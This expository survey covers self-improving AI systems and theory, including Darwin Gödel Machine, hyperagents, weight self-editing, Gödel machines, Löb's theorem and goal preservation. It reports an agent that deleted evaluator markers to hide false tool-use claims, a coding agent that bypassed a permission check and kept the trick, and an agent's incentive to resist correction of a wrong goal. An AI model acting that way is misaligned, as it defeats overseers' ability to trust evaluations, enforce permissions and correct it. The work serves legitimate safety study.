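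Heuristics posed the same problem because each one in AM was a large block of code. So in EURISKO, Lenat divided each heuristic into many small labelled parts, which made a change to one part more likely to produce a sensible new heuristic. This worked while the labels suited the subject. On this account, a program that improves itself by small changes must also keep improving the language it uses to describe itself, or useful changes become too rare to find.

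### Improvers that a language model rewrites

A language model makes this problem less severe, because it has read a great deal of code and most of the changes it proposes at least make sense. In 2023 Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues used one in STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. Their starting improver was a short program that took another program and a scoring function, asked the model for several better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. They then had the improver work on itself:

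Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(Iₜ, û),

where Iₜ is the current improver and û is the function that scores an improver. That score is the average result of the programs that the improver produces on a set of tasks.

With GPT-4, the process produced improvers that used established search methods. Some kept several promising candidates at each step, and others combined parts of good ones, as in artificial evolution. GPT-4's weights stayed the same, so STOP improved how the program used the model's suggestions but not the model itself. The method also depends on a capable model, as the results with weaker models showed.

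The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to a whole coding agent. It is named after the Gödel machine, a proposed program that would change itself only after proving the change useful, but it uses tests in place of proofs. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one, and has it edit its own code. It then tests the edited agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%, although the underlying language model did not change. Many of the gains came from better tools, such as one for viewing selected lines of a file, and from making several attempts and choosing among them.

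The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because editing its own code is a programming task, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents*. An agent that gets more reliable at fixing other people's programs will probably get more reliable at editing itself too. In their contrasting example, an agent that gets better at writing poems would not necessarily get better at editing its code. The machine also relies on a procedure, written by its designers, that uses the results of a failed task to choose what the agent should improve next, and the agent cannot change that procedure.

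The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed its evaluation, as EURISKO had, but in a different way. Its developers wanted to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used tools, and their evaluator detected such claims using markers in the agent's log. One agent earned a top score by removing the markers, so the evaluator could no longer detect false claims. The developers caught this because the archive records every change. In their later work on hyperagents, they put the evaluator outside the code that the system can edit.

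Wang, Piękos and colleagues reported in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) that a coding agent's score is often a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. A change that raises an agent's score may also make its code harder to improve further, and an agent with a lower score may have gained a tool that helps all its successors.

Their system therefore scores an agent by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 50 of 100 tests and its five children pass 45 each, while agent B passes 40 and its five children pass 55 each. A scores higher than B on its own, but A and its children together passed 275 of 600 tests (46%), while B and its children passed 315 (53%), so the system would favour B's line. This helps the system avoid overlooking agents that start slowly but learn faster, but it takes time, because the system has to produce and test some of a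 new agent's descendants first.

### Hyperagents

Zhang and colleagues' later system removes the fixed procedure that decides what to improve. It uses a hyperagent, a single program that combines a task agent, which works on the tasks, with a meta agent, which edits the program. Because the meta agent is part of the program, it can also edit itself.

The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent passes the task to a language model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent can run commands and edit files, and its instruction is to modify any part of the code. It can also read the results of earlier agents and see how many rounds remain. Each round then has these steps:

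1. A selection rule picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent's meta agent produces an edited copy of the whole program.
3. The evaluator tries the copy on a few tasks, and on the rest if it does well enough.
4. If the copy runs, it joins the archive with its score.

The selection rule gives each agent a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the agent's score, m is the average score of the best three agents, and n is the number of working children it already has. Suppose m is 0.60. An agent that scores 0.60 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.50 and has none gets 0.27. The rule would pick the weaker agent nearly three times as often, which keeps the search from concentrating on one line.

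Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. They first tested hyperagents on programming, with the same models and number of rounds as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The share of tasks hyperagents solved on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the older system's share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Hyperagents gained about as much without an improvement procedure designed for programming.

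They then ran the system on two other kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. In reward design, it wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the reward function had to train the robot to walk forward, but in the final test it had to train the robot to raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median scores on tasks that the search had not used. The highest possible score in paper review is 1.

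| Method | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent, before any changes | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

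The full system did better than both reduced versions, and the differences were statistically significant, so the archive and the changeable meta agent each seem to matter. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not significant. The safest conclusion is that the system did for itself roughly what people had done when they adapted its predecessor to each new subject.

The zeros in the table make the gains look larger than they are. The first hyperagent scored 0 in paper review because it did not give its answers in the form the grading program required, so the score did not measure the model's judgement. Later in one run, a version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time. An agent could therefore rise from 0 to about 0.49, over two thirds of the way to 0.71, by using the right form and accepting nearly every paper. The medians also understate how well the reduced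 versions did. At least one run without an archive reached 0.56, presumably because it had fixed the format.

Several meta agents added code to themselves to record results across rounds and calculate whether they were improving. Others added a memory of conclusions and plans. In one such memory, the agent noted that the 55th version reviewed papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, that the 64th was better balanced, and that the 66th had overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers. It then planned to combine the strict criteria of the 55th with the balance of the 64th. The agent assessed its record, planned a change and revised the plan when a change failed, which are the parts of metacognitive learning that Liu and van der Schaar describe.

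### Testing whether the improver improved

To measure a meta agent's skill, Zhang and colleagues introduced a score called improvement@k, or imp@k. The meta agent gets a starting task agent and k rounds in which to produce better ones, and it may not change itself. The score is

imp@k = score of the best task agent produced − score of the starting task agent,

with both scores measured on new tasks. Separate validation tasks determine which agent counts as the best.

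They then tested the hyperagents on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs and gave it 50 rounds. They selected each one by how much its descendants had improved, giving less weight to gains that came more generations later. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly judges an agent by its descendants. The transferred hyperagents had a median imp@50 of 0.630, compared with 0 for the original hyperagent.

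The transferred hyperagents brought both a meta agent and a task agent, so the researchers also transferred each part alone.

| Part transferred | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

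When only the meta agent differed, the original and changed improvers started from the same task agent and had the same number of rounds. This is very close to a same-start comparison, and the changed improver did clearly better than the original in every run. Among these systems, this is the best evidence that a program has improved its own improver and that the improvement carried over to a new subject.

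One weakness of this evidence is that the starting grader scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format. A meta agent could therefore get much of its imp@50 by noticing and fixing the format. Noticing such a failure is a useful and general skill, but it is much narrower than knowing how to improve a good grader. A cleaner experiment would give both meta agents a grader that already worked.

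Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred meta agent a working grader, ProofAutoGrader, and let the agent run for 200 rounds. Accuracy rose from 67% to 70% on the 100 test solutions, and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark, which includes the solutions used during the search. The new grader was better at recognising solutions that were almost or only partly correct, which the old one tended to give full marks or none. These accuracy gains, 0.03 and 0.04, are much smaller than 0.62.

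The second weakness is that the comparison matched the number of rounds but not the amount of computation, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A modified meta agent may call the language model more often within a round, up to a time limit, so some of the advantage could come from using more computation per round.

They also tested whether improvements build on each other by letting both the transferred hyperagents and the original hyperagent keep changing themselves for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. The transferred hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640, and the original nearly caught up at 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant, though five runs are too few to rule out a modest advantage. The transferred meta agents had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds without changing themselves, so four times as many rounds and the freedom to change added only 0.010 to the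 median. The transferred skill appears to have made early progress faster without raising the level at which progress stopped.

In these experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The language model, the tasks, the evaluator and usually the selection rule stayed fixed, and any of these could have set the limit. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

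In a further experiment, the researchers let the hyperagents rewrite the selection rule, which initially picked parents at random. In every run, the agents soon replaced it with a standard method for balancing promising candidates against neglected ones. Average performance on the two subjects was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the researchers' rule. The differences were not significant, and there was no evidence that the agents had found a better rule than the researchers'.

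Zhang and colleagues discuss gaming as a risk but do not report a case of it. The agents never see the test tasks, so they can't learn the answers in advance. They could still exploit quirks in the tasks that guide the search.

### Improving without task scores

Evaluating every new version takes a lot of computation and ties the search to the tasks in the evaluation. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) skips this step. Its agent edits itself using only the records of earlier self-editing attempts. Each record contains the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results, and its code changes.

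The search follows two lines of agents. Agents in the first line are told to look for abilities they lack and build tools to supply them, while those in the second are told to improve how they respond when an action fails. In each generation, both agents read the two records from the previous generation and edit their own code, and the edited agents become the next generation. Yang and colleagues run ten generations without selection, then test the last agent in each line.

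They ran the search once with GPT models and once with DeepSeek models, using a stronger model for editing than for the tasks. Averaged over the two lines, the final agents beat the starting agent on all three programming benchmarks with both model families. The largest gain was on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, where one GPT agent solved 55.1%, compared with 43.8% for the starting agent. Some of the other gains were tiny. The other GPT agent solved 44.9%, one task more than the starting agent.

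The DeepSeek search cost only $4.03 in computation. On the tasks where they could be compared, its agents did about as well as those from two searches guided by test scores, which cost roughly twice as much. But those searches used only ten tasks, so chance could easily have influenced which versions they kept. With more tasks, they would have been stronger competitors but would also have cost more.

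The agent gets some independent evidence from error messages and tests of its new tools, so this is not quite the kind of closed loop that Zenil doubts can keep improving. But the agent has no evidence about whether the tools help it do anything other than edit itself.

Yang and colleagues expected the skills to carry over because editing an agent involves reading unfamiliar code, finding faults and checking repairs, which are all useful in programming. The same overlap helped the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it gives little reason to expect progress in poetry. The GPT agents' changes suggest a further limit. The early ones included tools any programmer would want, such as exact text replacement and viewing part of a file. From the seventh generation on, most were tools for reading the records of earlier edits. An agent without outside tasks could keep perfecting such tools after they stopped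 being useful for other work.

To test whether it mattered that the improver changed, the researchers ran one search in which the original agent did all the editing. In another, the agents could not read the earlier records. The table shows the average percentage of 120 software problems that the final pair of agents solved.

| Search | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0 | 81.7 |
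| No records of earlier edits | 74.2 | 83.8 |
| Original agent does all the editing | 74.6 | 83.8 |
| Full SelfSearch | 76.2 | 86.7 |

The full method scored higher with both model families, but its advantage over the fixed editor was only two problems in 120 with GPT and three or four with DeepSeek. Each figure comes from a single search, and the AIDE experiment showed that the results of such searches can vary a lot. The comparison with the fixed editor is also between whole searches, so it is not a same-start comparison of the two editors.

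The useful tools worked with models other than the one used in the search. Agents from the GPT search solved more problems than the starting agent when run with a DeepSeek model, and agents from the DeepSeek search did the same with a GPT model.

### A model that edits its own weights

All of these systems change the code around a language model but not the model itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, without any training algorithm. The model worked on competition mathematics.

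At the start of a session, the model receives its graded answers to 256 practice problems. It can then write Python code that reads and replaces its weights. It can also run itself up to 20 times, either to answer practice problems with and without an edit or to record its activations. The edits apply to a copy, so the model doing the editing stays the same throughout the session. Before the model submits an edit, the researchers' software tests it on 256 reserved problems and reports the result to the model. The model then submits or withdraws the edit.

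The practice answers revealed a clear weakness. When the model finished an answer, it was usually right, but many answers ran out of tokens first. In one case it had the result and then repeated a single sentence 549 times. In an early session, the model compared its activations in 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and found the direction in which they differed. It then weakened that direction in one layer by replacing each of two weight matrices W with

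W − 0.05uuᵀW,

where u is a vector of length one that points in that direction. The edit removes 5% of whatever the matrix would have written along u and leaves the rest of its output alone. It raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

That session had no test on reserved problems, but Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions that included one. The model ended three of them without finding an edit worth keeping, and in two others it withdrew its edit after seeing the test result. It submitted its edits in the remaining three, and the researchers tried these on the same 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem. Gains are in percentage points.

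| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on new problems | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting in 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | Reversed layer 63's output along one direction and quadrupled it | 6.6 | 4.0 | 61.3% |
| 8 | Raised the same setting slightly in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 | 63.8% |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are much too large to be due to chance, but the gain in session 1 could easily be zero. The setting in sessions 1 and 8 affects how these layers carry information forward, and according to the model's explanation, raising it makes old information fade faster. Sessions 1 and 8 scored the same on the reserved problems, so those problems were only a rough guide. This may be partly because the software allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer in that test, compared with 16,384 in the final one.

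Most of the improvement probably came from finishing more answers. After session 8, the share of answers that ran out of tokens had fallen from 33.6% to 26.1%, a drop of 7.5 points, while accuracy had risen by 6.6 points. The edit seems to have made the model's existing ability easier to use, as sharpening does, but it is still valuable because the edited model needs no extra computation for each answer. To block some shortcuts, Fan and colleagues prevented the model from rescaling a whole matrix, which would work like changing the temperature, and their instructions ruled out edits that would make it stop early regardless of the problem.

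In a separate experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with strong random noise. The copy then solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values in the copy were corrupt, first attributed the fault to the earliest layers and tried several repairs that failed. It then compared the largest weight in each matrix with a typical one and found a matrix in layer 30 whose largest weight was 1,397 times the typical size. It capped the extreme weights there and in 19 other matrices, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage.

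When Fan and colleagues applied only the model's change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. The model had found the real fault, but its unnecessary changes elsewhere undid much of the benefit. It had tested the repair only as a whole, so it never found out which parts were helping. In later sessions, when the model worked on its own weights, the researchers told it to test the parts of an edit separately.

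Smaller models from the same family failed in different ways. The 2-billion-weight model wrote code that mostly did not run, and at one point wrote that it had no weights it could edit. The 4-billion-weight model tested its edits 17 times. The edited version solved nothing each time, yet the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any harm. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

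The smaller models could run experiments but did not use the results well. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. This is plausible, but the evidence is only one full session per task for each smaller model. The 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit in its first session, under the same token limit as the smaller models. It succeeded only after the researchers lowered the limit so that it could run more tests, which they did not do for the smaller models.

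The experiment also does not show that the model has special access to its own weights. The model studied them through code and measurements, as an engineer would, and another model with the same tools might have found the same edits. Fan and colleagues mention earlier work in which a more capable model edited a smaller one in this way.

The gains did not accumulate over the eight sessions, although Fan and colleagues describe the model in use as getting steadily better. Every session began from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before it. The three accuracies happened to come in rising order, which would occur one time in six if the attempts were unrelated. A worse edit in a ninth session could have replaced the best one, because the test on reserved problems compares a new edit with the original model, not with the model in use.

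The researchers leave running a session on a model that has already edited itself to future work. Such a session might reveal a new weakness or show that the easy gains were gone. To show that the edited model was also a better editor, they would need to compare it with the original from the same starting point.

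## Trusting a changed self: proof, track record and goals

When the Qwen model edited its own weights, software that it could not edit tested the result on reserved problems. An agent that can rewrite all of itself may have no such fixed check. Suppose the mathematics agent considers replacing the procedure that approves its changes. The current procedure has to approve the replacement, so a flaw in it could affect that decision and, through the replacement, every later one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys this and other difficulties that arise because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about and has to treat itself as a physical object in it.

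The agent could look for a proof that the change will help, or try the change and see whether its results improve. Either way, it needs a criterion for what counts as better, and some changes would alter that criterion.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part interacts with the world, and another, the proof searcher, looks for useful rewrites. The program can replace either part.

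The searcher starts from axioms, statements it may use without proof. They describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the machine knows about its environment, which events bring reward, how much computation costs, and the machine's own initial code. They also define the utility function, which measures success, for example as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher then works as follows:

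1. It writes a candidate program that would rewrite some or all of the machine, and tries to build a proof about it.
2. It adds lines to the proof one at a time. Each line has to be an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a record of something the machine has observed in its own memory.
3. If a line states that the rewrite beats carrying on, the machine runs the candidate program. Otherwise the search continues.

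The statement it needs, called the target theorem, is

U(rewrite now) > U(keep the current program),

where U is expected utility from that moment on. The right-hand side includes the benefit of any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. Suppose the mathematics agent solves 60 problems a day and has 100 days left. One candidate would raise this to 70 a day but delete the searcher, for a total of 7,000. If the axioms imply that the searcher would find a way to solve 90 a day within ten days, waiting would bring at least 10 × 60 + 90 × 90 = 8,700. The machine would then reject the candidate, although it improves on the current program.

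Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal", meaning that, if the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The new program need not be the best one possible, and the machine may never find a rewrite that passes. If the axioms include false assumptions about the world, a valid proof could also approve a harmful change.

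The test removes the need for a separate improver at each level. Utility reflects all the consequences of a rewrite, including its effects on later rewrites, so a single proof covers the improver, the improver's improver and so on.

Some of these proofs would be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The machine only has to show which utility is greater, without calculating either. But most improvements that self-editing agents have made are not like this. No known axioms determine how a small change to a language model's weights will affect its accuracy on problems that nobody has written yet. The machine can reason about probabilities and prove claims about expected reward, but someone has to supply probabilities that fit the world.

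Even with suitable axioms, a proof may not exist. Gödel showed in 1931 that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from them. If a proof exists, the machine may still lack the time or memory to find it. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, but argues that people can't do much in such cases either. This argument is weak, because people often adopt a change after seeing it work in tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

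### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

Schmidhuber's guarantee assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms. This becomes a practical problem when an agent tries to build a successor that will rely on the same axioms.

Let T be the agent's proof system, and let □S mean that T can prove the statement S. An agent that fully trusted T would accept, for every S, that if T can prove S, then S is true (□S → S). By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove □S → S only if it can prove S. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L equivalent to "if T can prove L, then S". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

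1. If T can prove L, it can also prove that it has done so, since it can check the proof. From these two facts and the meaning of L, it can prove S.
2. T can follow that reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □S.
3. Suppose that T also proves □S → S. Then it proves □L → S.
4. This is what L says, so T proves L, and therefore S.

If S is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that any system as strong as T that can prove itself free of contradictions can also prove that 0 = 1, and is therefore inconsistent.

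In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found that this result is an obstacle to self-modification. They call an agent a tiling agent if it would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose the mathematics agent acts only when T proves that an action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor with the same rule. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions, because the successor will meet new situations and may be better at reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place, calls reasoning about a more capable successor Vingean reflection, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents it as part of making sure that self-improving systems stay aligned with human interests. The agent needs a general argument. The obvious one is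 that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves safe is safe, so all the successor's actions will be safe.

The agent can read its successor's code to learn how the successor chooses actions. But it also needs to know that any action T proves safe is safe, and T cannot prove this. If T proved it for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove every action safe, including the harmful ones. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, an agent that relies on this argument cannot approve even an exact copy of itself if T is consistent and some actions are not provably safe.

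*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives the same result for an agent that departs from a default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. If the agent's proof system could prove that whatever it proves is true, the agent would prove that every alternative is at least as good as the default.

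Fallenstein and Soares also explain why it is dangerous for an agent to trust its later reasoning too much, using an example that needs hardly any logic. An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting seems fine. It reasons the same way at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox.

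An agent that uses ordinary set theory as its proof system escapes the paradox because it cannot trust its later proofs enough to justify waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle blocks the bad argument for waiting as well as the good argument for a safe rewrite. A solution would have to let the agent approve safe rewrites without letting it put off its work forever.

### Ways around the obstacle

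One solution gives each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and build T₂ from T₁ and T₃ from T₂ the same way. An agent that uses T₃ can prove that T₂'s theorems are true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. No system in the series is weaker than T₀, so the original agent can have only three successors.

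Fallenstein and Soares note that starting with T₇ allows seven successors, but any finite starting point allows only finitely many. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, which is an odd consequence of self-improvement.

They consider another of Fallenstein's results more promising. It provides an endless sequence of systems, each of which can endorse the next, but only for statements of the form "X holds at every time t", where a program can check X for any particular t. For example, X could be "the agent has not destroyed the world by time t". The claim that someone will eventually press the button does not have this form, because no finite amount of waiting could refute it.

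Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can still make decisions about reward under this restriction. If later rewards count for less, their total weight is finite, and the way the agent computes rewards meets some conditions, it can put "this action is at least as good as the default" into the required form. It can then justify rewrites indefinitely. They regard this as a partial solution, because the agent's trust covers only statements in that form and the argument assumes that the agent reasons about its environment by formal proof.

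They also argue that the Gödel machine faces the Löbian obstacle. If it declines a rewrite, it keeps running with the same axioms, which it cannot prove consistent. If those axioms were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so it might happen to adopt the best possible program. The machine therefore cannot prove that the rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

This argument applies only if a later rewrite might do better. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the machine gets the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. The axioms then imply that nothing is better than starting to press immediately, so the machine doesn't have to know whether its later proofs would be sound. But few interesting tasks have a known best strategy.

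In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to reasoners with limited memory and speed. The fact that real machines can examine only a limited number of proofs therefore does not remove the problem by itself. But engineers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, and an agent could likewise prove that its successor never runs out of memory without proving anything about T as a whole. The obstacle arises when the agent wants a general guarantee about actions it cannot foresee.

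In later work on tiling agents, James Payor describes a small result in which a proof-based agent trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions. One way to get this sort of trust is for the agent to prove only that each of its successor's actions will come with a proof of safety in T, which it can do by reading the successor's code. People who trust T can then conclude that the actions will be safe, although the agent itself never draws that conclusion.

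This seems best suited to rules that every action must obey. It is less clear how it would help an agent whose goal depends on someone eventually acting, because the agent with the button went wrong by relying on a guarantee that there would be a good argument later.

Agents could also rely on probabilities instead of proofs, since most real decisions don't require certainty, but probabilities alone are not enough. Fallenstein and Soares mention a system by Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities to get around Löb's theorem but ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

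Garrabrant and colleagues went further in 2016 with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A logical inductor revises its probabilities every day as it computes more. The researchers treat these probabilities as prices in a betting market and consider them reasonable if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

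They prove that any method that meets this condition learns to trust its own later judgement. Roughly,

Pₙ(S | Pₘ(S) > p) ≳ p,

where Pₙ(S) is the probability it gives to S on day n, m is a later day, and ≳ allows for an error that shrinks toward zero as n grows. For example, if the inductor assumes that next month it will consider a conjecture more than 90% likely, then today it should consider the conjecture at least about 90% likely on that assumption. Löb's theorem does not rule this out because the inductor's trust is approximate and never amounts to a proof that its later beliefs are true.

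The result guarantees only that the error becomes small eventually, not by any particular day. The method that Garrabrant and colleagues used to prove that logical inductors exist is also far too slow for practical use. More seriously, the theorem concerns one reasoning procedure that gets more time to think. An agent that replaced its procedure would need an argument that the new one also meets the condition, and another that good beliefs would lead it to act well.

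### Keeping the changes that pay

If an agent cannot prove in advance that a change will help, it can make the change and judge it by the results. This is hard if the agent has only one life, because it cannot go back and try the alternative.

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the success-story algorithm for such agents. Whenever the agent changes itself, it saves what it replaced and records the time and its total reward so far. This record is a checkpoint. From time to time, the agent calculates its average reward per hour from each checkpoint to the present. It keeps all its changes only if these averages rise from each checkpoint to the next:

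R/t < (R − R₁)/(t − t₁) < (R − R₂)/(t − t₂) < …

Here R is the total reward up to the present time t, and R₁ is the total when the agent made its first change at time t₁. If an average does not rise, the agent undoes its latest change and checks again.

Suppose the mathematics agent earns 2 points per hour for 100 hours, 3 per hour for 50 hours after its first change, and 2.5 per hour for 20 hours after its second.

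| Measured from | Reward since then | Hours since then | Reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 400 | 170 | 2.35 |
| Change one | 200 | 70 | 2.86 |
| Change two | 50 | 20 | 2.50 |

The average rises from 2.35 to 2.86 but then falls to 2.50, so the agent undoes change two. Although 2.50 is better than its lifetime average, the agent was doing even better before the change. The remaining averages rise, so the agent keeps change one.

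Every average runs to the present, so an early change gets credit for what later changes achieve. As in Lu and colleagues' method, this can favour changes that make the agent better at improving itself, without measuring that ability separately. However, an early check could remove such a change before its benefits appear.

Schmidhuber reports that learners using the algorithm solved a complex task in which they could observe only part of their surroundings. The learners' own modifiable programs made all the changes. This shows that the approach can work, but these programs also helped decide when the checks took place, so a harmful change could delay its own removal unless the designers limit how long the agent can go without a check.

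Luck also affects the comparison. Suppose the agent's hourly rewards are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points. Even if change two made no difference, there would be about a 17% chance that the average reward after it was at least half a point below the average before it. A useless change also has about an even chance of passing its first check. Later checks use more evidence, but each one is another chance for the agent to remove a good change after an unlucky spell.

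The algorithm also compares one period with another, so the effect of a change in the world can look like the effect of a change in the agent. If users start to send easier problems at hour 150, the agent's earnings might rise from 3 to 4 points per hour. If the agent also changes itself at that hour in a way that lowers its earnings by half a point per hour, it will earn 3.5, and the change will appear to have helped. If the problems had become harder, a useful change could have looked harmful.

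An agent that can copy itself can avoid this by giving the old and new versions the same problems. It can also require stronger evidence than a higher average. The Statistical Gödel Machine (2025) still requires approval for a change, but bases it on a statistical test instead of a proof.

Suppose both versions answer the same n randomly chosen problems, and each answer scores between 0 and 1. If the new version is no better than the old one, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of its average score being higher by at least d is no more than

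e^(−nd²/2).

Keeping this chance below 5% requires about 2,400 problems when the observed advantage is 5 percentage points, and about 60,000 when it is 1 point. Other tests may need fewer, but small improvements always take many more problems to confirm than large ones. An agent that has already made the easy improvements may spend most of its computation on testing.

The agent must also allow for the number of changes it tests. If it tests 20 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The Statistical Gödel Machine therefore limits the total chance of error and divides that allowance among the tests. A simple scheme would allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving it, so the total never exceeds 5%. For the same 5-point advantage, the first change would need about 3,000 problems and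 the tenth about 7,900.

These calculations assume that the agent draws fresh problems at random from the kind it will face in use, and they cover only its current performance. To get the same assurance that a change made it better at improving itself, the agent would have to count each complete run of self-improvement, rather than each answer, as one observation. The experiments on self-editing programs have usually had between one and five runs.

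More data also does not help if the score leaves out something important. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that bypasses a permission check. Because this helps it complete the task, the agent gets a high score and saves the trick as a reusable skill. A larger test that measured only completed tasks would make the agent more confident in keeping the skill.

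### When an agent would keep its goal

Adding respect for permissions to the coding agent's score would change its criterion for success. Other changes to the criterion might make it worse, so it matters whether an agent that could change its own goal would do so.

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues showed that the answer depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose the mathematics agent's goal is to give as many right answers as possible to its next 100 problems. It expects to get 90 right and leave the rest blank. If it instead adopted the goal of giving as many answers as possible, right or wrong, it would guess quickly, answer all 100 and get 50 right.

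| How the agent judges the change | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, predicting its new behaviour correctly | 90 | 50 |
| By whichever goal it will have afterwards | 90 | 100 |
| By its present goal, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 90 | 90 |

An agent that judges changes to itself by its present goal, and correctly predicts how they will affect its behaviour, will keep that goal. An agent that judges by whichever goal it will have later has a reason to adopt one that is easy to satisfy. An agent that ignores how a new goal would affect its behaviour is indifferent between goals and could change its own by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that the first kind of agent can safely be allowed to modify itself, because it makes only changes that do no harm by its present goal. Similarly, the Gödel machine can replace its utility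 function only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one.

The proof assumes that the agent plans perfectly and that the world responds to the agent's actions, not to its goal. The second assumption can fail if others can inspect the agent. Suppose a school will send it another 100 problems only if its goal includes admitting uncertainty. Adopting that goal might then lead to more right answers, so the agent would have a reason to change its goal even when judging by its present one.

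Goal preservation is also desirable only if the goal is good. If designers specify the goal incorrectly, an agent that reasons this way has an incentive to avoid correction, because the corrected agent would do worse by its present standard.

Tětek and colleagues (2021) dropped the assumption of perfect planning. They considered agents that sometimes fail to choose the best action, have slightly wrong goals, model the world inaccurately, or discount the future at the wrong rate. They found that an agent that sometimes fails to choose the best action can deteriorate exponentially if it can modify itself, but that the harm from the other three faults does not grow over time.

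This can happen when an agent discounts future rewards. Suppose it gives each day's reward 90% of the weight of the previous day's, and sometimes chooses a plan whose present value is up to one point below the best. A loss of 8 points in 20 days, or 68 points in 40 days, counts as about one point today. Without self-modification, the agent can reconsider when the day arrives and avoid nearly all of the loss. If it has already modified itself to accept the loss, it no longer makes that correction.

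This is a worst case. The agent's errors might be harmless, and limits on lasting changes could stop small mistakes from becoming large ones. Still, the result shows that an agent can lose its goal even if it always judges by the right one, simply by being careless about changes whose harm lies far in the future.

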